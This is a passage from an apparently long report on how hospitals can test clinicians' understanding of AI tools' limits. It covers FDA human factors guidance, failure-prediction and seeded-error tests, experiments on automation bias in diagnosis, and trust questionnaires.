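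Fifteen people are enough to find common mistakes. If 20% of users would misread the missing flag, the chance that at least one of 15 does so is 1 − 0.8¹⁵, or about 96%. For a mistake that 5% of users make, the chance is only 54%. Even if all 15 answer correctly, up to 18% of users could still get it wrong, at 95% confidence. So a clean result is good evidence that the design doesn't mislead most people, but it can't show that dangerous misreadings are rare.

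Testers should examine each failed critical task in a validation test rather than score the test by an overall percentage. They ask the participant what led to the failure, and the maker decides whether to change the design. The FDA prefers design changes to more training because training depends on memory. Hospitals could do the same. For example, if a sepsis score is uninformative until the blood count is back, hiding it until then would be safer than teaching several hundred nurses to ignore it.

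Human factors tests can make a product look better than it is. The FDA warns makers that people in early tests may be unrealistically well trained, capable or careful. Even a well-run test shows only that a sample of users understood the product, not that the staff of a particular hospital do. Software that the FDA does not regulate as a device may never have gone through such a test.

The FDA's final guidance of 29 May 2026 deals with how much of this work a maker should send to the agency. The official notice, the Federal Register's *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2026), describes it as non-binding. It has applied since 1 August, and it divides applications into three categories:

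- Category 1 covers changes to an existing device that do not affect its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling. The maker sends a conclusion and a short summary.
- Category 2 covers devices with no critical tasks, changes that affect none, and cases where the maker can justify leaving out test data. The maker explains why.
- Category 3 covers the rest, and the maker sends a full report with validation results.

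The 2022 draft would have put every new device with a critical task in category 3. According to Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, the main change is an extra decision step that lets the maker argue that test data are unnecessary because similar interfaces have been used safely, the interface is simple or the existing safeguards are adequate. Lenz, who advises device companies, expects reviewers to ask for the data in many cases anyway.

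At a public briefing in July, the FDA stressed that the categories determine what a maker submits, not what testing it should do. It also recommends that makers keep their human factors records even when they don't submit them, so a hospital can reasonably ask to see them.

One of the FDA's examples shows where the method stops being useful for AI. A maker improves the algorithm in software that detects lesions in the gut but doesn't change the interface or labelling. Fiala and Maiorana place this in category 1, with no new test data. That makes sense if the concern is a confusing screen, but a doctor who has learned over two years which lesions the old version missed may be wrong about which ones the new version misses, and no one will have checked. A hospital should retest its users after such an update.

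The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices encourages makers to provide clear labelling that explains what the AI does, its limitations and how to use it, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Because the FDA counts labelling as part of the interface, makers can test whether users know the limitations it lists, but a knowledge task will not cover limitations that nobody has written down. The draft does not appear to have become final. The FDA put the final version on its B-list of guidance to publish if resources allow.

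### Predicting when the tool will fail

In a failure-prediction test, the clinician sees a series of real cases and predicts whether the tool will be right or wrong on each. The hospital already knows the answers from its silent run. Unlike the earlier formats, this one tests case recognition directly.

The percentage of cases in which a clinician correctly predicts whether the tool is right is a misleading score when the tool is accurate. Suppose the tool is right about 95 of 100 patients. Clinician A knows nothing about it and always answers "right". Clinician B spots 4 of the 5 failures but also doubts the tool in 10 cases where it is right. A scores 95% and B scores 89%, even though only B identified any failures.

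| | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, clinician says "right" | 95 of 95 | 85 of 95 |
| Tool wrong, clinician says "wrong" | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Share of all predictions correct | 95% | 89% |
| Average of the two rates | 50% | 85% |

A does better on the simple score, although only B would ever stop an error. Someone who always answers "right" gets a score equal to the tool's accuracy, so the more accurate the tool is, the higher a clinician can score without understanding it. Averaging the two rates corrects for this, because always giving the same answer earns 50% however good the tool is. Reporting both rates is still better, since missing a failure and doubting good advice do different kinds of harm.

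B's result is also very imprecise, because catching 4 of 5 failures gives a 95% interval from 38% to 96%. The hospital could instead choose 20 cases in which the tool was right and 20 in which it was wrong. If B then caught 16 of the 20 failures, the interval would run from 58% to 92%. But clinicians may notice how often the tool fails and become more suspicious of it than they would be on the ward. At the real failure rate, B would doubt the tool 14 times in 100 patients and be right to do so 4 times. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long each check takes.

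Which failures should go into the test? Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding whether a group of cases is worth teaching:

coverage = the tool's errors in the group ÷ all the tool's errors

error ratio = the tool's errors in the group ÷ its correct results in the group

Suppose a sepsis alert is wrong about 200 patients in its silent run. Among the 150 patients who are in their first hour and have no blood count, it is wrong about 60 and right about 90. Coverage is 60 ÷ 200, or 30%, and the error ratio is 60 ÷ 90, or 0.67. This group is well worth teaching clinicians about and testing them on. Stringham and colleagues used an error ratio of 0.5 as their cut-off, which means the model fails at least one time in three, but they note that a lower cut-off may be right for medical diagnosis.

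Stringham and colleagues also ran an experiment on whether people can learn when a language model fails. Mozannar and colleagues had earlier taught people where GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, tends to go wrong, but found that this didn't increase the number of questions they answered correctly with the model's help. Stringham and colleagues suspected that the problem was partly the score. A person may correctly judge that the model will fail and still answer wrong, either because they can't solve the question themselves or because they use the model's answer despite their doubts, having nothing better. The number of correct answers doesn't measure what that person has learned about the model.

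They therefore repeated the experiment and scored predictions instead. Twenty participants saw 20 multiple-choice questions on subjects from marketing to anatomy. For each, they said whether they would use the AI, would not use it or were uncertain, and gave a reason. They then studied descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same 20 questions again in random order.

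Scores rose for 18 of the 20 participants, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points and the others 11. The results by subject were much less even. Accuracy improved in 10 subjects (one of them a mixed group of questions that matched none of the descriptions), stayed the same in one and fell in four:

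| Subject | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High school computer science | 33% | 33% |
| Anatomy | 50% | 40% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Nearly all the subjects that improved were named in the descriptions. In the four that got worse, participants seem to have applied a description to questions it did not fit. This mistake is probably the most useful lesson for a hospital, because a nurse who has learned that the sepsis alert is unreliable in the first hour may start to ignore it for every new patient, including those whose blood count is back. A good test therefore includes cases that resemble a known limit but that the tool handles well.

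Some of the average gain may come from participants seeing the questions twice, because no group repeated them without the teaching. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends, and none of the questions involved a patient. Even after the teaching, the lowest individual score was 25%. The researchers had first tried to recruit online workers, but even after they rewrote the instructions, only two of six workers gave answers that showed they had understood the task. Any hospital that builds such a test should try out the instructions first.

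As models improve, there may be fewer error patterns to teach clinicians. On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 had five kinds of problem above the cut-off, together accounting for 37.6% of its errors. The newer GPT-4o had only one, accounting for 11.2%. Two models are weak evidence, and both are far behind current ones. But if the pattern holds, a strong model's remaining errors will be rare and scattered, and clinicians will struggle to predict them from the case alone.

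For a language model, showing the answer as well may be more realistic, since clinicians see it in practice. Iyamu and colleagues describe a Chinese study in which general practice trainees read simulated GPT-4o answers to exam-style questions and marked each as correct, incorrect or uncertain. This was the only performance-based test among the 12 studies they reviewed.

A trainee who knows medicine but nothing about the model can do well on such a test. A pass shows that the trainee can check these answers when told to, but not that they know when an answer needs checking. The "uncertain" option also needs a scoring rule. In a clinic, doubting a wrong answer is nearly as good as rejecting it, because the doctor will look it up. But if the test counts doubt as catching an error, a trainee who marks everything "uncertain" will catch every error, so the results must also include the share of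 correct answers the trainee doubted.

### Seeded errors in simulation

In a seeded-error test, clinicians do the actual job with the tool rather than answering questions, as they do in the formats above. The organisers deliberately put errors in some of the tool's output. For a note-drafting tool, a doctor might see an actor playing a patient, receive the draft note and sign it when satisfied. The draft contains an allergy the patient never mentioned and a dose ten times too high.

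The score includes both the share of seeded errors the doctor catches and the share of correct content the doctor wrongly changes or rejects. Without the second measure, a doctor who rejected every draft would get full marks. An observer should also record what the doctor does after noticing an error. This format is the only one of the five that shows the doctor using fallback knowledge, because the doctor has to write the correct note or treat the patient without the alert.

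It is also the slowest, so each person meets only a few errors. If a doctor catches 5 of 6, the 95% confidence interval for their detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. That is too wide to judge individuals well, but the results can be pooled across a department. If 30 doctors each meet six errors, the hospital can use the 180 results to see which kinds of error doctors miss, and change the training or the tool accordingly.

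Doctors who know they are being tested expect a trick and may read every line of the tool's output, which few do at the end of a long clinic. Organisers can reduce this effect by keeping most of the output correct, not saying how many errors it contains, and adding the usual interruptions and time pressure. The errors should be ones the tool has actually made, because an invented blunder, such as a pregnancy in a male patient, is easier to catch than a plausible wrong dose. The exercise should take place in a practice session with no real patients, and participants should learn afterwards what was wrong.

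Medical schools can test this understanding in an exam they already use, the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which examiners score what students do at a series of timed stations. Gong and colleagues propose an AI station with scenarios such as a wrong AI diagnosis that leads to a dispute with the patient, or an AI-written note that conflicts with the clinical facts. Examiners would give up to 20 points for checking the data, 30 for ethical judgement and 50 for communicating with the patient.

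With that weighting, a student who never noticed the problem with the AI's output could still score 80 out of 100. A hospital worried about safety should make catching the error a condition of passing. There is a reason to emphasize communication, since patients will ask about AI advice and Iyamu and colleagues found that existing measures almost entirely neglect the ability to explain it. The ethics criterion is weaker because students earn credit for correctly citing China's data protection law, which is closer to a knowledge question.

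The panel also recommends situational judgement tests for attitudes. Students read about a conflict, such as a doctor disagreeing with an AI recommendation, and choose among responses. These tests are cheap to run, but they record what students say they would do, and most students can guess the approved answer. The whole scheme is based on experts' ratings of importance and feasibility. Gong and colleagues report no results from students who have taken the station, so nobody yet knows whether it distinguishes safe users from unsafe ones.

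Few hospitals could run a simulation for every tool, and they probably don't need to. A few must-pass questions are enough for software that sorts administrative messages. A sepsis alert or stroke tool justifies adding a failure-prediction test, which staff can take on a computer in under an hour once someone has collected the cases. Simulation makes most sense where a missed error could kill a patient before anyone else notices it.

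## Whether understanding the limits prevents errors

Hospitals test clinicians' understanding of AI tools because they expect someone who knows a tool's limits to make fewer mistakes with it. That is plausible, but clinicians can know the limits and still make mistakes for many reasons. In one recent trial, doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did clearly worse when a language model's advice contained errors.

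### The argument in four premises

Take the sepsis alert that needs a blood count in the first hour. It gives a low score to a patient who arrived 40 minutes ago and has sepsis. If the nurse's knowledge of the limit is to protect this patient, four things have to be true:

1. She knows that the score is unreliable without a blood count.
2. She sees that this patient has no blood count yet.
3. She has her own judgement of whether the patient has sepsis, and the low score has not shaped it.
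4. She acts on that judgement and calls a doctor despite the low score.

A written test measures only the first premise, that clinicians know the tool's limit. In an invented example, 70% of nurses know the limit, 50% of those notice the missing blood count, 80% of those reach a sound judgement of their own, and 90% of those act on it. Knowing the limit then protects the patient in about 25% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9). Teaching that raises the share who know the limit to 95% brings the total to 34%. An on-screen reminder that raises the share who notice the missing count from 50% to 90% brings it to 45%, even if no more nurses learn the limit beforehand.

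Clinical skill can also prevent the error, even when a clinician does not know the tool's limits. A nurse who has never heard of the blood count problem may examine the patient, recognise sepsis and disregard the score, provided she is willing to act on her own judgement. So an experiment in which experienced doctors resist wrong advice does not show that they understood the tool.

### Two experiments from 2023

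The best-known experiment on automation bias in medicine is a mammography study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, the standard grade for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first 10 mammograms, to build confidence, and wrong for 12 of the other 40. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and diagnostic reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers graded correctly:

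| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers got most of these mammograms wrong. The size of the drop is harder to interpret because, as Diagnostic Imaging reports, the researchers did not compare these results with reading without AI. The drop therefore combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of real products, and no patient depended on the answers. The experiment also does not test understanding of the tool's limits, because the researchers set out to make the readers trust it.

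Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, used an online survey to ask 457 hospital clinicians whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. With predictions from a deliberately biased model, their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas behind the prediction, which could have revealed that the model was using irrelevant features. Their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two falls could easily be due to chance.

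The 11-point loss is a better estimate of the harm from wrong advice than the 37- to 60-point drop in the mammography study, because it is measured against the clinicians' own unaided performance. But it comes from written cases, and the two tasks are very different.

### Knowing the limit

The most direct evidence on knowledge comes from a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary reference sources. Half the doctors got the model's recommendations unchanged,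 and the other half got them with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three doctors scored the reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with the faulty set, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The participating doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with the faulty set.

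These averages appear to cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the doctors with the faulty set did as well as the others on their three sound cases, they got about 62% of the flawed cases right, because the average of 90.5 and 62 is about 76. That would be a serious loss, although they would still have answered most of the flawed cases correctly. Some doctors may never have read the wrong advice, since about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

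The trial has the same limitation as the mammography study. The comparison group received correct advice, so some of the 14-point difference may reflect help that the other group missed rather than harm from the errors. A doctor who would have got a hard case wrong without any advice is still counted as misled.

A more important limitation, which Sánchez points out, is that every participant had the training. The trial therefore shows that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these doctors from errors in the AI's recommendations, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. The training was also general and did not cover the kinds of error in these recommendations, whereas a hospital introducing a particular product would teach doctors about that product's errors. The result is good evidence against relying on AI literacy alone, but weaker evidence against teaching a tool's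 specific limits.

### Recognising the case

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested what happens when people learn about a specific limit of an AI tool. They recruited 418 members of the British public to judge a tool that estimates from a photo whether a mole is melanoma. Each participant received one of five introductions. The fullest included a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photo could change the result a lot. Everyone then saw 15 real predictions and rated how much they trusted each one and how accurate they thought it was.

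Participants who saw the demonstration took in its message, averaging 3.99 on a five-point check, compared with 3.40 for the others. But the demonstration had little effect on how well their trust matched the tool's performance. They differed from people who got the briefest introduction on some of the case-by-case measures, but not on a general trust questionnaire once the researchers allowed for earlier differences between participants. Trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

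One likely reason is that the limit was hard to apply. Someone who knows that blur can cause a model to make errors may still not know whether it has done so in the photo in front of them. The blood count limit is easier to use because a nurse can look up the result.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had learned beforehand. On average, the set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in how closely case-by-case trust matched performance, and the introduction added about 3%. This difference probably arose partly because the tool was more accurate on some sets than on others, which would make the gap between trust and accuracy vary between sets even if everyone gave the same ratings. In the trust ratings themselves, the cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction another 5.4%. The participants were lay people who rated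 predictions without having to act on them, so the study is only indirect evidence about clinicians.

Errors of omission are especially hard to recognise. A radiologist can examine and reject a mark on a healthy area, but a cancer that the tool has missed has no mark to examine. In an experiment that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 examinations with and without AI. On the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. Eye tracking suggests that this happened because readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when the AI had not marked them, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it compared the same readers with and without AI, so the drop indicates that using the AI made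 them worse at finding these cancers.

These readers could have known that the AI misses some cancers. To use that knowledge, they would have had to search every unmarked image as carefully as they would without the AI, which is hard to keep up and uses up much of the time the tool saves.

AI-drafted text causes a similar problem. Medical Economics describes a study in which 20 doctors handled AI-drafted replies to patients. Three-quarters thought the drafts were safe to use, yet experienced doctors missed errors in them. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less watchful because most drafts were fine. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports a pilot on 100 real hospital admissions. Residents changed a smaller share of the AI-written summaries than of those written by doctors, and senior doctors who reviewed the summaries found more inaccuracies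 in the AI-written ones. This is what one would expect if the residents had overlooked errors they could have caught, though it doesn't prove that they did.

### Having an independent judgement

A clinician who suspects the advice is wrong still needs a better answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) studied this with 20 radiology residents in Turkey. Each resident read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Every case had two versions, one with a suitable estimate and one with an estimate 33 to 80 percentage points away from it. Residents saw only one version of each case, recommended what to do next and rated their confidence in the estimate from 1 to 5.

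| | Suitable estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents: correct recommendation | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced residents: correct recommendation | 91% | 89% |
| Early-stage residents: median confidence in the AI | 4 | 3 |
| Advanced residents: median confidence in the AI | 5 | 1 |

The early-stage residents became less confident when the estimate was wrong, but their share of correct recommendations in cancer cases still fell from 92% to 48%. Many of them probably had no better basis for their decisions, and a warning that the AI can be wrong would not have taught them to grade a tumour. Even with a suitable estimate, they put only 44% of the cancers in the right BI-RADS group.

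The advanced residents had completed a breast-imaging rotation and were also further into their training, so the study cannot separate the effects of the two. Their task may have been easy, because the wrong estimates were far off and the written reports already described what the images showed. Asking for a confidence rating on every case may also have reminded everyone to question the AI. The study had no group without AI, so it does not show how much of the early-stage residents' fall in performance was harm from the AI.

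*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar difference between trainees and fully trained clinicians, but on much weaker evidence. The tool it tested underlines sentences in a child's records that match the diagnostic criteria for autism and suggests a diagnosis. Each of 21 clinicians judged two cases with the tool and two without. When the tool was wrong, trainees made the right decision in none of 4 cases and trained clinicians in 4 of 6. The 95% intervals overlap, running from 0% to 49% for trainees and from 30% to 90% for trained clinicians. That is too little data to support the paper's conclusion that trainees are especially prone to over-reliance, although the larger difference in the Turkish study makes that conclusion more believable.

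One of the autism cases also gives a reason not to blame every error on the AI. The records of a child called River still contained, by mistake, a sentence stating that River had autism. The tool suggested that River did not have autism, and only two of the six clinicians who used it decided correctly, but only three of the six who worked without it did.

Clinicians may also lose the skill they need to judge independently. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel called adenomas. When they worked without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% in the three months afterwards. The study was not randomised, and a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall.

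AI does not always have this effect. In *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), 576 medical novices at a Chinese hospital learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Those who trained with AI assistance were later more accurate, even without it. However, they also made more of the same mistakes as one another than novices who had the AI only while doing the task. Where a hospital relies on a second reader to catch the first one's errors, two readers who learned from the same AI may miss the same tumour.

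### Acting on that judgement

The last premise has the least evidence. Most experiments record only the doctor's final answer, so they cannot show whether a doctor who got the diagnosis wrong had it right before seeing the AI's advice. To find out, researchers would have to ask for a diagnosis both before and after showing the advice.

Doctors can defer to advice from people as well as from AI. Sánchez cites an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. If that holds generally, teaching doctors about AI addresses only part of the problem, because some would also defer to a confident colleague.

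Doctors can also make errors by sticking to their own judgement when the tool is right. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, also in Sánchez's review, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers gave one possible explanation, which they did not test, that doctors dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. A course that only taught doctors to be suspicious could make them do this more often. The trained clinicians in the autism study may also have dismissed correct suggestions, since they decided correctly in only 9 of 16 cases when the tool was right.

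Some evidence from real clinics is more reassuring about whether doctors defer to AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers could not reliably tell apart notes that doctors wrote with and without the chatbot's help, which suggests that the doctors were not just copying its assessments. But the comparison doesn't show what the doctors would have done if an assessment had been wrong.

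### Training and design as remedies

Supporters of training can fairly reply that these experiments mostly tested general courses or none at all, and left clinicians to find the errors unaided. A better interface could tell them which cases to doubt. The best evidence for this comes from a second trial by the Pakistani group. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained doctors six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues:

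- a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations
- an accuracy rating for each recommendation, with a coloured traffic light, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three language models from different families

Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain is useful, but the true effect could be anywhere from trivial to large. It fits the four premises well, because the traffic light does the recognising for the doctor. The trial cannot show which of the two cues worked, but the traffic light is more likely because the benchmark figure is the same for every case.

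The result may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, and such errors may be easy to detect with three other models. When a model makes a mistake of its own, others trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and the light would be green for wrong advice. A hospital that wants such a light should test both the light and its staff on the tool's real errors. It should also count how often the light is green when the advice is wrong, since a green light may make doctors check less.

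Some forms of explanation help. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and at least one image. Step-by-step reasoning from the model improved their accuracy most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Written reasoning may work better than Jabbour and colleagues' heat maps, which show only which areas of an image influenced the model's output, because a radiologist can check each step against the image, although a model can write convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

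The timing of the advice also matters, but the evidence is mixed on whether it should come before or after doctors form their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports experiments in which doctors deferred more to the AI if they saw its suggestion before forming their own view, especially when it came with an explanation. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier work in which making people commit to an answer first reduced over-reliance. But the radiology paper cites research in which suggestions improved diagnosis if they came before the doctor had a hypothesis and hardly helped afterwards.

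These findings are compatible because early advice influences doctors more, whether the advice is right or wrong. The benefit of showing advice late therefore depends on how often the tool is right compared with the hospital's doctors. If the tool is usually better, asking doctors for their own answer first could lower overall accuracy, even though it prevents some errors.

The evidence for training is less direct. Stringham and colleagues showed that people can learn to predict some of a language model's failures, but did not test whether this prevented errors in patient care. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models after AI-literacy training. However, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60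 doctors, again enrolled only people with training, so it can measure the effect of the model but not of the training. According to RSNA, the radiologists' society, Dratsch has suggested teaching users how a system reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammography experiment tested neither approach.

A trial that randomised doctors twice could settle much of this. Half would be trained on the tool's known limits, and within each half, some would receive sound advice and others faulty advice. If faulty advice lowered untrained doctors' scores by 15 points and trained doctors' scores by 8, training would have prevented about half the loss. The researchers should also check how trained doctors do with sound advice, in case training has only made them reject more advice, whether sound or faulty.

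### What a passed knowledge test predicts

Studies that test clinicians' knowledge of a tool and then count how often they follow its wrong advice are hard to find, so nobody knows how much a high score lowers the risk of an error. The experiments do suggest that passing such a test should help most when clinicians can tell from facts about the patient that the tool may be unreliable, such as a missing blood count or an age outside the tested range, and when they have another way to do the task.

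Passing a test on an AI tool's limits predicts much less about whether a clinician will catch an error when the error leaves no visible sign. A radiologist can get full marks on the causes of missed cancers and still look less carefully at a scan the tool has not marked. A pass also predicts little about a junior doctor who knows that the tool can be wrong but cannot make the diagnosis without it. For that doctor, a test of unaided diagnosis would probably be more informative than more questions about AI.

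A wrong answer on the test is easier to interpret than a right one. A nurse who believes the sepsis score is reliable from the first minute has no reason to look for the blood count, so if the score is wrong, only her own examination can protect the patient. Such misunderstandings are worth correcting before the tool goes live, but even if clinicians answer every question correctly, that is no reason to drop the second reader or the on-screen warning.

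A hospital that already runs sessions with deliberately planted AI errors can check its test of understanding with little extra work, by comparing staff members' earlier scores with how many errors they caught. If nurses with full marks catch 70% of the errors and the rest catch 65%, more teaching of the same facts is unlikely to help much, and the hospital would do better to change the tool's display.

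## Measuring trust by questionnaire and by behaviour

Counting the planted errors that staff catch measures what they do with a tool's advice. Researchers more often ask clinicians how much they trust the tool, which is easier but measures only the trust they report. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, used both measures. The nurses and doctors gave wrong advice lower trust ratings than right advice but still accepted half of the wrong advice.

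### How trust, reliance and trustworthiness differ

Researchers have defined trust in hundreds of ways. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes one definition as particularly influential. It comes from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 model of trust between people in organisations, in which people trust someone when they accept the risk of being let down because they expect that person to do what matters to them. Trust in this sense requires something to lose, so a doctor who lets software suggest a title for a lecture is not trusting it, because a bad title does no harm.

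Trust is a state of mind that researchers cannot observe directly, but they can count acts of reliance in the records. Clinicians cannot directly observe a tool's trustworthiness either, so they form an impression of it from the tool's past results, its interface and what colleagues tell them. Researchers call this impression perceived trustworthiness.

Each pair can come apart:

- Trust and reliance: a nurse who thinks the sepsis alert is useless still orders a lactate test whenever it fires, because a ward rule requires it.
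- Trust and trustworthiness: a nurse moves from Emory to the University of Michigan, where an alarm from the same sepsis model is about half as likely to be correct. She trusts it as much as she did before.
- Reliance and trustworthiness: a doctor with 20 patients waiting signs every note that a language model drafts. An update makes the drafts worse, and the doctor goes on signing them.

The best reason to ask people about trust is to learn what their behaviour alone would not reveal. The first nurse, for example, is only obeying a rule, and she will probably ignore the alert if the hospital drops the rule.

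### The main questionnaires

The most cited trust scale is the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, which Jian and colleagues published in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five of the statements express distrust, such as "The system behaves in an underhanded manner", and seven express trust, such as "The system is reliable". To get one score, researchers usually reverse the distrust ratings, so that a 6 becomes a 2, and average all 12.

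Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) review the weaknesses of the 12-statement scale in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*. The scale tends to produce answers that are too favourable, and its wording is so general that some statements make little sense for health advice. Few nurses, for example, could say whether a sepsis score is underhanded. Later analyses also found that the statements measure two related things, trust and distrust, which a single average hides. A nurse who finds the alert reliable but is very wary of it might give every statement a 6, which averages 4.3 once the distrust statements are reversed. A nurse with no opinion who gives every statement a 4 scores 4.0. Their scores are nearly the same, although the first nurse would probably use the alert and check it, while nobody knows what the second would do.

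A more basic objection is that most scales measure perceived trustworthiness, not trust. The item "The system is reliable" describes the tool, and a person can disagree with it and still follow the tool's advice.

TrAAIT is a questionnaire in which clinicians use five-point scales to rate an AI system they work with. Its developers started with 93 clinicians and validated it at an urban cancer centre. They proposed that a clinician's trust in one system predicts their willingness to adopt it and how they feel about AI in general afterwards. Asking about a named product is a clear improvement on asking about "the system". But the same people reported both their trust and their willingness to adopt in the same survey. Someone who tends to tick high numbers will score high on both, so a link between the two is weak evidence about what clinicians will do with a wrong recommendation.

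Kopka and colleagues went further and compared their own scale with behaviour. TAIGHA is for patients and other lay users, but its development is a good example of what "validated" means:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1, wrote 60 candidate statements, and software removed those that were too alike or did not group consistently with the others. That left 28.
2. Ten experts rated each statement for relevance. The researchers kept the ten that at least nine experts approved, five on trust and five on distrust.
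3. Thirty lay people checked that the wording was clear.
4. In the main test, 385 people in the UK read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, a non-urgent appointment and self-care. They then saw AI advice, chose again and filled in the scale.

Answers to the trust statements were very consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.94 (alpha approaches 1 when people answer a set of statements in the same way). Some of this consistency is to be expected, because "I feel positive about relying on the AI’s advice" and "I feel comfortable about following the AI’s health advice" are nearly the same statement. A high alpha shows that a scale measures something consistently, but that may not be trust.

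The comparison with behaviour is more informative. For 146 participants, the advice differed from their first choice, so they had to decide whether to switch. The correlation between trust score and switching was 0.35 for the new scale, 0.24 for the Jian scale and 0.07 for a questionnaire on general willingness to trust technology. Scores on the new scale therefore account for about 12% of the variation in who switched. The 95% intervals for the new scale (0.20 to 0.49) and the Jian scale (0.09 to 0.39) overlap a lot, so the new one may not be better. Participants filled in the scales after deciding, and people who have just followed advice may rate it more highly to justify their decision.

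Other recent scales differ mainly in what people judge. *The Mediation of AI Trust on AI Uncertainties and AI Competence*, a survey of nurses, used an eight-item scale about AI as a whole. *Development and Validation of a Questionnaire to Assess the Radiologists’ Views* covers trust, hopes, fears and views on implementation, and radiologists gave similar answers when they retook the questionnaire. Its developers have since made a version for physicians about language models. Reshetnikov, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Validation of the ATRAI Questionnaire*, note that earlier research on physicians' attitudes to these models used unvalidated questionnaires. Sloss, in *Adapting a scale to assess clinicians’ situational trust in AI*, is converting a six-item scale for self-driving cars into one about an early warning score. *Human and AI Trust* (2025) presents a scale for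 non-experts who use tools that predict cancer.

| Questionnaire | Sample item | What the person judges |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse survey | "I would rely on AI without hesitation" | AI in general |
| Jian scale | "The system behaves in an underhanded manner" | One system |
| TAIGHA | "I think following the AI’s advice could pose health risks" | One piece of advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | "How likely are you to act upon the AI-based recommendation?" | One recommendation |

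For a hospital, items about one recommendation are the most useful, because it can compare the answers with whether that recommendation was right.

### What a trust score cannot show

A problem with most of these scales is that a higher score means more trust, which is good or bad depending on the tool. In the nurse survey, a nurse who strongly agrees that she would rely on AI without hesitation gets the highest mark for that item, but a safety officer should worry about her.

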